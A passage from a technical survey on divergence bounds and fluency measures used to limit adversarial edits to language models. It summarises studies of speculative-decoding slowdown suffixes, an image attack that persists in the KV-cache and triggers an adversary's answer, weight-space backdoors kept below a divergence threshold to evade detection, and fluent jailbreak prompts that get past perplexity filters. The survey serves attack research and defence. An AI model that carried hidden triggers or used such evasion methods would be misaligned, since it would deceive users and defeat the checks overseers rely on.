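If the edited distribution comes first in the KL divergence, inserting something the reference model hardly ever writes produces a large divergence, while suppressing something it often writes, such as a warning, produces a small one. Putting the reference distribution first reverses this. An edit can then make a token appear half the time with a divergence of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however unlikely the token was.

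The order also changes the best edit. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for each order. With the reference first, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives q(y) = β p(y) / (λ − R(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the token that started at 0.001, with β still at 0.2, this raises the probability to 0.80, compared with 0.13 when the reference comes second.

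Work on training language models has no settled preference between the two orders. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) notes that TRPO puts the old policy first. In the paper's own comparison, that order made training more stable but gave a worse final model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also got better results on mathematical reasoning with the trained model first. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) got better results with the reference first, but its reference was a rough heuristic that the model did not need to match closely. In that order, the penalty mainly stopped the model from discarding plausible tokens and left it free to explore others.

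### Adding up the cost over a response

Like the log-probability of a text, the divergence between two models' whole responses is a sum over tokens:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₜ E[ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) ]

This equation is the chain rule, where qₜ and pₜ are the two models' distributions for token t given the text so far, and E is an average over that text as written by the edited model. If each token adds 0.01 nats, the total is 2 nats for a 200-token response and 20 for a 2,000-token one. A fixed limit per token therefore allows more total change in longer responses.

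An adversary can concentrate the divergence from the reference model in a single token. If the reference model opens an answer with a certain word once in a hundred times, and an edit forces that word but changes nothing afterward, the total divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Later tokens add none because both models continue identically from the same opening, even if the resulting answer is very different from the usual one.

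The measured divergence also depends on which model generates the prefixes. Suppose an edit raises the probability of an opening token from 0.001 to 0.129, which adds 0.51 nats of divergence, and that only after this token do the two models differ, by 2 nats at each of the next 50 tokens. The chain rule gives a total of 0.51 + 0.129 × 100 = 13.4 nats. A researcher who measures the same per-token divergences on text generated by the reference model will see that opening in only one response in a thousand, and will get 0.51 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.61 nats.

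Entesari and colleagues measure divergence on text from the reference model, and they warn that this measurement isn't the divergence between whole responses. Text from the reference model is the right choice when the reference comes first in the divergence formula, because the chain rule then averages over prefixes generated by the reference model.

### Picking the best of n samples

An adversary can shift the output distribution without changing the model by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Anyone who can send prompts can do this, and the model generates every response.

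To find the cost, rank the possible responses by reward, and let u be the share of the reference model's output that scores below a given response. That response wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could have produced it. Best-of-n sampling therefore multiplies its probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, a ratio that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. Among winning responses, ln u averages −1/n, so the average log-ratio is:

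ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is exact if no two responses tie and an upper bound otherwise. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for both orders of the KL divergence, and the bound with the reference distribution first is n − 1 − ln n.

| n | Edited first, nats | Reference first, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
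| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 94.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 |

The second column grows slowly, by at most 0.69 nats each time n doubles. The third column grows almost in proportion to n because best-of-n sampling hardly ever returns a poor response, while half of the reference model's responses are below its median. At n = 100, a median response is about 10²⁸ times less likely than under the reference model.

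When the model has only a few likely answers, the true KL divergence from the reference model is lower than the formula based on n alone gives. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence is at most the average of ln [(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε], where ε is the winning response's probability under the reference model. If ε is always 0.5, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats even with a thousand draws, while the formula based on n gives 5.91.

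Best-of-n sampling and the reweighting formula are equivalent when the reward is just success or failure. Both raise the total probability of success without changing the relative probabilities of the successful responses. If one response in a thousand succeeds, an adversary who draws 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. The resulting output distribution has a KL divergence of 3.7 nats from the original, exactly the same as reweighting to a 63% success rate.

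### Converting a norm limit into a divergence limit

Limiting how far the logits move also limits the KL divergence. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove that if no logit moves by more than d, the divergence at that token is at most d²/2 (at a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unscaled). The proof bounds the variance of the logit changes. If the largest and smallest changes differ by s, the variance is at most s²/4, and the divergence is at most half that, s²/8. When all changes lie between −d and +d, s is at most 2d, which gives the bound d²/2.

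With d = 0.1, the KL divergence between the two models is at most 0.005 nats per token, or 1 nat over a 200-token response. This bound holds in both directions and after any preceding text, so it doesn't matter which model wrote the text so far. But KL divergence is an average, so one token's probability can still rise by up to 22%. Over 200 tokens, those increases can multiply to a factor of e⁴⁰ for a particular, very unlikely text.

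The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because a small measured divergence is compatible with a large change to the logits. When 5 is added to one logit, the bound on the divergence is 25/8, or about 3.1 nats. The actual divergence was 0.51 nats for the token that started at a probability of 0.001, and it is only 0.0006 nats for a token that starts at one in a million. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) makes the general point that changes to rare tokens can add arbitrarily little KL divergence.

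Wu and Xu also measured how much divergence arises without an adversary. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions in different numerical formats and compared the distributions for the first token of each answer. When they switched from 32-bit numbers to BF16, a common 16-bit format, the largest logit change averaged about 0.26. The bound for d = 0.26 is 0.034 nats, but the measured divergence was only 0.0006 to 0.0008 nats. Rounding the weights to 8 bits raised the largest logit change to 0.97 and the divergence to 0.010 nats. A limit of d = 0.1 is therefore stricter than the difference between two ordinary ways of running the same model.

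Even these small divergences can change the text. Many systems always pick the most likely token, so a tiny shift can change their choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Every later token is then conditioned on different text. BF16 changed the top token on 1.2% to 1.8% of the questions, always where the two leading logits had been less than 0.25 apart.

Other papers bound the divergence using the Euclidean length of the whole vector of logit changes. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves that the divergence is at most a quarter of the squared length. This bound is never tighter than s²/8 and can be much looser. If an edit raises some of Qwen's 152,064 logits by 0.1 and lowers the rest by 0.1, the vector has a length of 39 and the bound is 380 nats, while s²/8 gives 0.005 nats.

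### From the last activation to the output

The model computes its logits by multiplying the last activation by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. If an edit adds a vector u to that activation, each logit changes by the dot product of its row with u, which can't exceed the length of the row times the length of u. If the longest row has length 2, a vector of length 0.05 changes each logit by at most 0.1, so the limit of 1 nat over 200 tokens applies again.

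Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, state the link as a single inequality:

KL(attacked ‖ clean) ≤ L²/(4κ²) × (distance between the two activations)²

L is the largest factor by which the step from activation to logits can stretch a distance, and κ is the sampling temperature. If L is 10 and κ is 1, the constant is 25, and moving the activation by 0.1 shifts the output distribution by at most 0.25 nats. Doubling the temperature divides the bound by four.

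The inequality assumes that L is finite, and it applies to the activation that feeds the logits. Using it for a vector of length 6 added at layer 8, as in some latent adversarial training, also requires a bound on how much the later layers can amplify that vector. Nguyen and Zhu tested attacks on embeddings in two very small models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M. They searched directly for perturbations that raised the divergence over a set of adjectives, and in one case changed GPT-2's description of a laboratory from "open" to "closed". They didn't compare the measured divergences with the bound.

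Entesari and colleagues did measure both vector length and divergence, while steering a model with 1.2 billion parameters towards responses that a reward model scored highly. Their own method replaces the length penalty with half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the reference probabilities. For small edits this is close to the KL divergence, so a vector pays for its effect on the output instead of its length. These are averages over 100 prompts:

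| Method | Vector length | Divergence, nats | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | 340 | 47.5 | 9.60 |
| No penalty | 475 | 162 | 9.31 |
| Direct KL penalty | 459 | 120 | 8.49 |
| Length penalty | 48 | 0.9 | 8.39 |
| AISP, an earlier steering method | 2,632 | 304 | 9.28 |

A vector's length is a poor guide to how far it moves the output. AISP's vectors were more than five times as long as those found with no penalty, but the divergence was less than twice as large. With the variance penalty, the vectors were 28% shorter than with no penalty, and the divergence was 71% lower.

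The direct KL penalty did worse than the variance penalty on both reward and divergence. Entesari and colleagues don't establish why. Part of the reason may be that the full KL gradient has to account for each token's effect on all later tokens, and estimates of that effect from samples are noisy. The variance formula, however, holds only for small edits. For the token whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.129, it gives 0.012 nats, while the true KL divergence is 0.51 nats.

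### Attacks that keep the visible answer close

Several 2026 attacks aim to change something other than the model's ordinary answer, and use a KL term to keep that answer close to the clean model's. Two of them slow the model down by interfering with speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small, fast model draft several tokens that the large model then checks in a single pass. When the large model rejects a draft token, the rest of that draft is wasted. *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) add a suffix to the prompt that makes rejections more common.

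*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) alters an image so that a model chats normally until a user asks a trigger question, such as which stock to buy, and then gives the adversary's answer. The attack works even after the system has hidden the image from the model, because the model's stored calculations for later text are still influenced by it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) edits the model's weights to plant a hidden behaviour. All four studies put the clean model first in the KL term, and in that order inserting unusual text raises the term only a little.

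| Study | Text on which the term compares the two models | Tokens covered | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The response so far, after the clean prompt and after the prompt with the suffix | 20 positions | Average of at most 5, 7 or 15 nats, depending on the task |
| Jones and colleagues | The attacked model's own response | Up to 20 positions, each at the start of a draft | Penalty with weight 0.01, 0.1 or 1 |
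| Dobre and colleagues | The clean model's replies to harmless questions | First 30 tokens of each reply | Penalty with weight 0.3 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Eight fixed prompts | The evaluated positions in each prompt | Average below 0.01 nats on every prompt |

In theory, a suffix could slow speculative decoding without changing the answer. Under the standard sampling rule, the large model accepts a token drafted by the small model with probability 1 minus the total variation distance between their distributions. The adversary only has to increase that distance, and could do so by changing the small model's distribution alone.

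Sun and colleagues reduced the speed-up by about half on average. On maths problems with Vicuna-13B, an older open-weight model, and one of the strongest drafting methods, it fell from 5.47 times to 1.83 times. Their limits were very loose, although they conclude that the attack preserves output quality. An average KL divergence of 5 nats, with the clean model first, means that the tokens the clean model would write become about 150 times less likely, in the geometric mean. In an ablation in the same setting, output perplexity was 2.5 for the clean model, 49.2 under the full attack, and 334 when they optimised only for rejections. The full attack therefore produced more normal text than optimising only for rejections, but the text was still far from clean.

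The full method slowed the model more than the version with no KL term did, so the ablation shows no loss of attack strength from staying close. However, the full method also changed the search by removing from each step the part that would alter the KL term to first order. Adding the KL term without this projection weakened the attack slightly, with the model's speed-up at 3.73 times, compared with 3.30 times when there was no KL term.

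Jones and colleagues found a much steeper trade-off. They used one suffix for a whole task, whereas Sun and colleagues optimised a new one for each prompt. They tested four drafting methods on maths problems. In all but one configuration, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 restored 70% to 93% of the model's lost accuracy and removed 66% to 95% of the attack's effect on the number of tokens generated per pass. Most of the slowdown had apparently come from changing what the large model wrote. These results cover only one penalty on one task, and in two configurations the smallest penalty made the attack stronger.

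The exception supports the theoretical route. In that configuration, the small model was a separate program that read the suffix itself, so the attack could change the small model's drafts without changing the large model's answer much. The attack still reduced the number of tokens per pass by 12% to 16% at every penalty weight.

*Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a third attack, which raised the average time per maths problem from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds and largely preserved accuracy. According to Jones and colleagues, the attack's prompt template places the adversarial text after the marker that begins the model's turn. This placement gives the adversary more direct control than a suffix inside a document, and may explain why accuracy was better preserved.

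For the image attack, the KL term covers only replies to harmless questions, so it doesn't directly oppose the answer the adversary wants. Whether the term reduced the attack's success depended on when the system hid the image from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. When the system hid it just before the trigger question, the attack succeeded about as often with the term as without it, and the harmless replies improved for all four target answers. For an answer recommending a phone, their quality score rose from 0.46 to 0.92. When the system hid the image right after the first exchange, adding the term lowered the success rate from 62% to 32% for a car recommendation and from 50% to 18% for the phone, and the harmless replies didn't consistently improve.

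The KL term may not explain all of this. The version that included it also ran for 3,000 steps instead of 2,000, varied the wording of the trigger question and cut the harmless replies to random lengths. On a second model, Gemma-4-12B, Dobre and colleagues instead trained the image to make the clean model's complete replies likely. Averaged over replies sampled from the clean model, that objective differs only by a constant from the KL divergence with the clean model as its first argument. The attack succeeded in 73% of conversations after six harmless exchanges, and the worst harmless reply in each conversation scored 0.97 on average, compared with 1.00 for the clean model.

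The weight edit has the strictest limit of the four, at 0.01 nats per token. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* compares two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned the same way with different random seeds. They differed by 0.057 nats on average, more than five times the limit, although GPT-2 is not the model under attack and its normal variation may be different. The limit is close to the 0.010 nats that Wu and Xu measured after rounding Qwen's weights to 8 bits. But it applies only to the text of eight prompts, so a hidden behaviour that those prompts never trigger adds nothing to the measured divergence. The study also cautions that passing the limit doesn't guarantee that complete answers stay unchanged or that other detectors will miss the edit.

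## How is fluency measured, and how do the measures fail?

A fluency requirement applies to the text alone, unlike a distributional limit, which compares two models. *GenAug* (2020) defines fluency as how closely a text imitates grammatically and logically correct human writing. Nobody has a formula for that, so researchers use substitutes, from word counts to panels of human readers. Each substitute misses some kinds of bad text, and optimising for a good score can produce them.

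### Choosing the model that scores the text

Perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text. An attacker who edits a prompt can score it with the attacked model, which is already running. This works badly for edits to activations or weights, because an edited model gives its own output a high probability even when the output is gibberish. If an edit makes a model repeat one word forever, that text has a perplexity close to 1 under the edited model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored every text with a separate model, OLMo2-13B.

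An outside model's scores reflect its training data. *GenAug* measured perplexity with GPT-2 fine-tuned on two million reviews, so fluent text that doesn't resemble a review gets a high perplexity. A perplexity of 30 under one model may mean something different from 30 under another.

Rare words also raise perplexity without making a text less fluent. *GenAug* gives the example of "Zimbabwe", which is less frequent than "France" but just as fluent. Its main measure, SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio), corrects for each token's overall frequency:

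SLOR = (1/n) Σ [ ln p(token | text so far) − ln p(token) ]

Suppose "France" has a probability of 1 in 10 in its sentence and 1 in 10,000 overall, while "Zimbabwe" has 1 in 1,000 in its sentence and 1 in a million overall. "Zimbabwe" adds 6.9 nats to the total used to compute perplexity and "France" only 2.3, but both add ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the sum in SLOR. But this correction for word frequency also favors repetition even more than perplexity does. If a text has repeated "Zimbabwe" so often that the scoring model gives the next one a probability of 0.9, that token adds 13.7 to the SLOR sum.

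### Length, repetition and punctuation

*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng et al., 2022) used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of 2,786 passages from high-quality Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores fell with length until they became fairly stable at about 100 tokens. If perplexity measured quality, the scores should have been similar at all lengths.

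Short texts have high perplexity because their tokens have little context. In one example, two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 when scored separately and 60.6 when scored together. If the first sentence had not made the second more predictable, the pair's perplexity would have been about 107.

Repetition has a larger effect. Wang and colleagues copied the end of each passage and added it again one or more times:

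| Change to the passage | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token added once more | 235 | 70.2% |
| Last token added 12 more times | 35 | 0.4% |
| Last 10 tokens added once more | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens added 12 more times | 4.8 | 0% |

The second row also shows that average perplexity can mislead. Adding one stray token raised perplexity in most passages, as it should, but lowered the average by 43% because a few passages with enormous scores dominate it. In a separate run, removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280, although readers would hardly notice the difference.

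### Finding a few odd tokens in a long text

Perplexity over a whole text can hide a short string of nonsense. In this made-up example, a text has 200 tokens, each with a log-probability of −3, and an edit replaces ten of them with tokens at −9:

| Text | Perplexity, whole text | Perplexity, worst 10-token window | Average log-probability of the 10 least likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20 | 20 | −3 |
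| Ten odd tokens together | 27 | 8,103 | −9 |
| Ten odd tokens, evenly spread | 27 | 37 | −9 |

Scoring text in sliding or fixed windows exposes a cluster of improbable tokens. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which protects AI search rankings from manipulated product descriptions, splits the first 1,024 tokens into blocks of ten and flags the text if the worst block's score exceeds a threshold. If the odd string in the example fell half in one block and half in the next, the worst score would drop from 8,103 to 403. Fixed windows also reduce the effect of length on the score, so Boreiko and colleagues use them to apply one threshold to prompts of different lengths.

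Measuring perplexity in windows causes false alarms, because ordinary text also has surprising stretches. The perplexity filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) dropped about one in ten ordinary requests. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web links and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. In its tests on emails, windows of 20 tokens worked best. The filter did extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text.

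Averaging the log-probability of only the least likely tokens finds odd tokens anywhere in the text. The example makes this measure look better than it is, because every ordinary token in it is equally likely. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024) points out that the probabilities in human writing fluctuate from token to token, so a clean text also has some very unlikely tokens. A name or a number can be as unlikely as an adversarial token. Repetitive text, by contrast, may have no unlikely tokens once the pattern is established.

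*To Burst or Not to Burst* describes other measures based on single tokens, including the average rank of tokens among the model's candidates and "burstiness", the standard deviation of a token score divided by its mean. Researchers use these measures to detect machine-written text by looking for text that is too predictable. A fluency score based on perplexity doesn't penalize text for being too predictable, because lower perplexity always counts as better.

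### Counting repeated words

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It needs no language model. A ten-word sentence with six different words scores 0.6, and repeating that sentence once lowers the score to 0.3. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so comparisons need texts of similar length.

Research on editing a model's factual knowledge often uses a related score. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) calls it "fluency" and computes it from the entropy of the text's word pairs and triples, weighted 2/3 and 4/3. Entropy is highest when every pair and triple is different. A text of 101 words with no repeated pair scores 13.3, and one that alternates between two words scores about 2. Shuffling the first text into nonsense would probably leave its score at about 13.3.

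Misspellings can raise a variety score because each one counts as a new word. *GenAug* tracks spelling mistakes separately for this reason. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) counts only sequences whose words all appear in a dictionary of the target language. That removes the reward for misspelling, but a random list of dictionary words still scores well.

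### Grammar checkers, gibberish classifiers and language-model judges

A grammar checker applies fixed rules and may not flag the same errors that people notice. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine attacks that replace words in short reviews to fool a classifier. The grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who compared each altered text with its original reported new errors in 40.6%.

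Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors don't make readers more suspicious, but this may come from a reversed label. Their questionnaire asked whether each text respected grammar rules, so a "yes" meant the text was grammatical. The attack with the fewest reported errors on that question had the most when readers saw the originals, and vice versa.

A gibberish classifier is a model trained to separate meaningful text from nonsense. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses one as an input filter and runs it on the entire prompt, including the system instructions and a worked example. Such a classifier can detect kinds of nonsense that a repetition count misses, but its training examples limit what it detects.

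A language-model judge scores text according to written instructions, and the wording of those instructions can change the score a great deal. *SilentStriker* (2025), a study of attacks that flip bits in a model's stored weights, tells its judge to be as generous as possible and to ignore logic and coherence. Text that may be meaningless can still score 60 to 80 out of 100 if some of its words are recognisable. Macocco and colleagues also tell their judge to ignore relevance and wider coherence, but on their scale of 0 to 2, incomprehensible or repetitive text gets 0. The same repetitive paragraph could therefore pass in one study and fail in the other.

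### A direct comparison of the measures

Macocco and colleagues tested several of these measures while studying "conditioning", making a model write about a concept or avoid it. They used base and instruction-tuned versions (the latter trained further to follow requests) of four open-weight models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. They conditioned the models with a prompt, light fine-tuning or one of three kinds of steering.

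Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from generic prompts such as "Tell a story". The 60 concepts included carrots and chemistry. A larger model, OLMo2-32B, judged the results.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 1,200 continuations themselves under the same instructions, without knowing which model or method had produced them. Of the 1,188 fluency scores in the results table, the judge and the human rater agreed on 1,004, differed by one point on 169 and differed by two on 15. The weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. On a separate set of 30 texts, the human raters' average kappa with one another, across all the criteria, was 0.82, so the judge is usable but noisier than a person.

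They then computed rank correlations between judged fluency and the cheaper measures. The correlation was 0.81 for type-token ratio and 0 for perplexity.

Perplexity failed in both directions. Repetitive text scored as highly predictable, and original prose scored as surprising. Some of their examples, scored with OLMo2-13B, show how misleading the order can be:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
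| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence from a story about a rabbit who dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

Text that repeats itself gets a low perplexity because each repetition makes the next one more predictable. If 20 new tokens have a loss of 3 nats each and the following 80 repeat them at 0.05 nats each, the average loss is 0.64 nats and the perplexity is 1.9, compared with 20 for the new tokens alone. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that perplexity, measured with Llama 3.1 8B, did not agree with judged coherence after edits to models' internal activations, and suggests repetition as a possible cause.

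The figure of 0.81 needs some care. Steering often made these models repeat the target concept, so repetition was the main problem in their text, and the judge's instructions named it as a fault. The human check doesn't remove that bias, because the human raters followed the same instructions. The correlations are also based on 48 averages, one for each of eight models under six conditions (five methods and no edit), so they don't show how well type-token ratio ranks individual texts. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for subtler methods. It would also be a poor choice for an attack that produces nonsense made of many different words.

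### How a low average can hide an error

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a more basic limitation. If a transformer predicts some sequence confidently and correctly at every length, there must be other sequences that it gets wrong while its perplexity stays low. The proof uses a copying task, in which a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to write it out again. Log-perplexity here is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct bits. The proof assumes that:

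- the model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, with "compact" position embeddings, a condition that most current ways of encoding token positions meet;
- it always writes the most likely bit;
- no probability it computes falls below some tiny positive number;
- there is an endless string of bits whose every opening stretch it copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than ½.

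We take the first N bits of that string and flip one. An earlier theorem shows that such a transformer is continuous, meaning that it gives nearly the same output probabilities for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions. One flipped bit is a share of 1/N, so any sufficiently long string qualifies. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That error adds a limited amount to the total negative log-probability, which is divided by N to get the log-perplexity. For large enough N, the log-perplexity of the failed string is therefore below −ln(1 − γ) plus any positive margin we choose.

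Suppose a copy of a 1,000-bit string has one flipped bit, and the model gives each of the 999 correct bits a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit a probability of one in a million. The average negative log-probability is 0.0148 nats per bit, so the incorrect copy has a perplexity of 1.015, close to the perfect score of 1.

Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, using strings of zeros and the same strings with a final 1. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the 1 collapsed, while the two log-perplexities converged. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because of its occasional tendency to stop early. If the model samples its bits at random, the argument holds only if N × γ is also well below 1, so that random copying errors are unlikely.

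The theorem concerns correctness, not readability, and it doesn't specify how long a string has to be for a particular model. But the averaging problem also applies to ordinary text. Deleting one "not" from a long answer can reverse its meaning and hardly change its perplexity. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) makes the related point that a sentence can be fluent and still have the wrong meaning.

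Apart from averaging, perplexity can mislead because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.9, while another is right 95% of the time and always gives its choice 0.999. Their log-perplexities are 0.325 and 0.346, so the more accurate model looks worse. Veličković and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained a transformer to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s. On strings as long as those in training, lower perplexity went with better predictions (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, so lower perplexity went with worse predictions. A researcher who picks a scoring model for its low perplexity could likewise choose one that is less accurate on unusual text, which adversarial text often is.

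### When the score becomes the target

Most of these failures come from text that nobody had optimised against the measure, but an attacker can also add a fluency score to the objective and search for text that scores well. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) did this with jailbreak prompts, penalising high perplexity under the attacked model. The search lowered perplexity partly by repeating tokens dozens of times and partly by finding strange text to which the model assigned high probability. One result read as nonsense but had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B, almost the same as the fluent sentence about the rabbit had under a different model.

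They made two repairs. First, they averaged the penalty over several scoring models, since text that exploits a quirk of one model is less likely to exploit two or three at once. Second, they added a penalty for repeated tokens. Each distinct token adds (c − 1)^1.5 to this penalty, where c is the number of times it appears, so two appearances add 1, five add 8 and 21 add about 89.

Thompson and Sklar assumed that swapping in a repeated token might typically reduce surprise by 1.8 nats, and set the weight on this sum so that the penalty for a first repetition equals that reduction. A second repetition of the same token adds another 3.3 nats to the penalty.

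Both repairs are incomplete. The repetition penalty treats "the" like any other token, so it can penalise normal long sentences, but it doesn't penalise text that repeats an idea in different words. Scoring models trained on similar data may miss the same flaws. Thompson and Sklar regard human or language-model evaluation as the better standard, but it took too many resources to run inside the search. They describe the repaired prompts as similar to human writing, although some of their examples still drift between topics and break off mid-thought.

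Classifiers have the same weakness. *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write adversarial prompts for image generators, with a reward for variety and a penalty based on a gibberish classifier. After long training, the model began to abuse punctuation, which made its prompts more varied, and the classifier mostly failed to flag them. *GenBreak* added a hand-written rule against this. Among the attacks it compared, the one with the highest lexical diversity (how little the prompts overlap) often produced random combinations of words and symbols.

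### Do readers notice?

Other fluency measures are usually judged against human ratings, but those ratings also depend on the question raters are asked. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* asked two annotators to rate fluency from 1 to 5 and found only moderate agreement. Morris and colleagues instead proposed testing whether people suspect that a text has been altered. Judges see real and altered texts in random order and guess which is which, and an edit passes if no more than a set share of judges call it computer-altered.

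In a test by Dyrmishi and colleagues with 378 people, participants called 60.3% of the adversarial texts computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. At those rates, they would be right about 69% of the time on an even mix of the two. Even for the least suspected of the nine attacks, participants called 46.5% of the texts altered. They suspected 86.8% of the adversarial texts with the lowest clarity rating and 25.5% of those with the highest.

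These readers knew that a program might have swapped some words, and no text was longer than 50 words. Someone skimming a long document would probably notice less. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing looked for attacks in research papers. They found synonym swaps hard to spot even though they knew that someone had altered a paper.

The 2023 attacks replaced words one at a time, while newer models can rewrite whole passages. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had people and Llama 3.3 paraphrase personal stories to fool an automatic lie detector. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically each version followed from a short summary of the story. They rated the model's paraphrases as highly as the originals, and the human ones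 lower. The model's paraphrases made 90.6% of the false stories pass as true, but only 4.2% of the true ones pass as false. However, the raters judged whether the stories were plausible and were not asked whether anyone had tampered with them.

Readers are also poor at detecting ordinary AI editing. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people one human-written post and three that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3 4B had revised. Their accuracy was 49%, and when unsure they tended to assume that a human had written the post. Because three of the four posts were altered, calling every post human would score 25% and calling every post altered would score 75%, unless the calculation gave both kinds equal weight. More detailed instructions to the AI made its edits easier to detect, even when the instructions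 told it not to sound like AI.

People can also notice an insertion without recognising its purpose. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested chatbots that inserted ads into their replies. Depending on the version, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. In the versions that displayed a "sponsored" icon, about half said they had not noticed the icon.

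## How much attack strength is lost when adversarial text must read naturally?

Published estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to nearly 90 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from differences in how studies define natural text. Some require people to agree that an edit preserves the original meaning, while others only require the text to pass a perplexity filter. The loss also depends on how hard the attacker tries to meet the requirement.

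### Adding fluency to the objective

The first measurements come from attacks on text classifiers, such as programs that label film reviews positive or negative. The attacker changes a few words of a correctly labelled text until the classifier mislabels it. Early attacks mostly tried synonyms one at a time. They couldn't follow a gradient as attacks on images do, because one word can't be changed gradually into another.

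Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, got around this by optimising a table of probabilities instead of a text. The table has a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and the classifier reads a blend of token embeddings drawn from it. The whole calculation is then smooth, so fluency and similarity can enter the objective as penalties:

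attack loss + λ₁ × (negative log-probability of the text) + λ₂ × (1 − similarity to the original)

The attack loss reaches zero once the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one by a set margin. A separate language model computes the log-probability. The similarity score matches each token of the original with the closest token in the edited text, using the language model's internal vectors. Guo and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and chose λ₂ between 20 and 200.

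After the search, the program draws up to 100 real texts from the table and stops at the first one that fools the classifier. On 1,000 news items, this cut a BERT-based classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. A heavier similarity penalty made the edits milder, but the attacker needed more tries to reach the same result.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the fluency penalty with examples but report no attack success rates without it, so how much it weakens the attack is unknown. In one example with the penalty, the attack changed a news item about Turkey's talks to join the European Union into one about Barcelona's. The edited texts contained more non-words and stray fragments when the penalty was removed.

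The Barcelona version is grammatical, but it no longer reports the same news. In another example, the edit changed a claim that no limit exists for pesticides in water to one that the limits vary. The classifier, which labels whether the claim follows from another sentence about pesticide limits, switched from "contradiction" to "entailment". The new label is arguably correct for the edited claim, but the edit still counts as a successful attack.

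### Limits matched to human judgement

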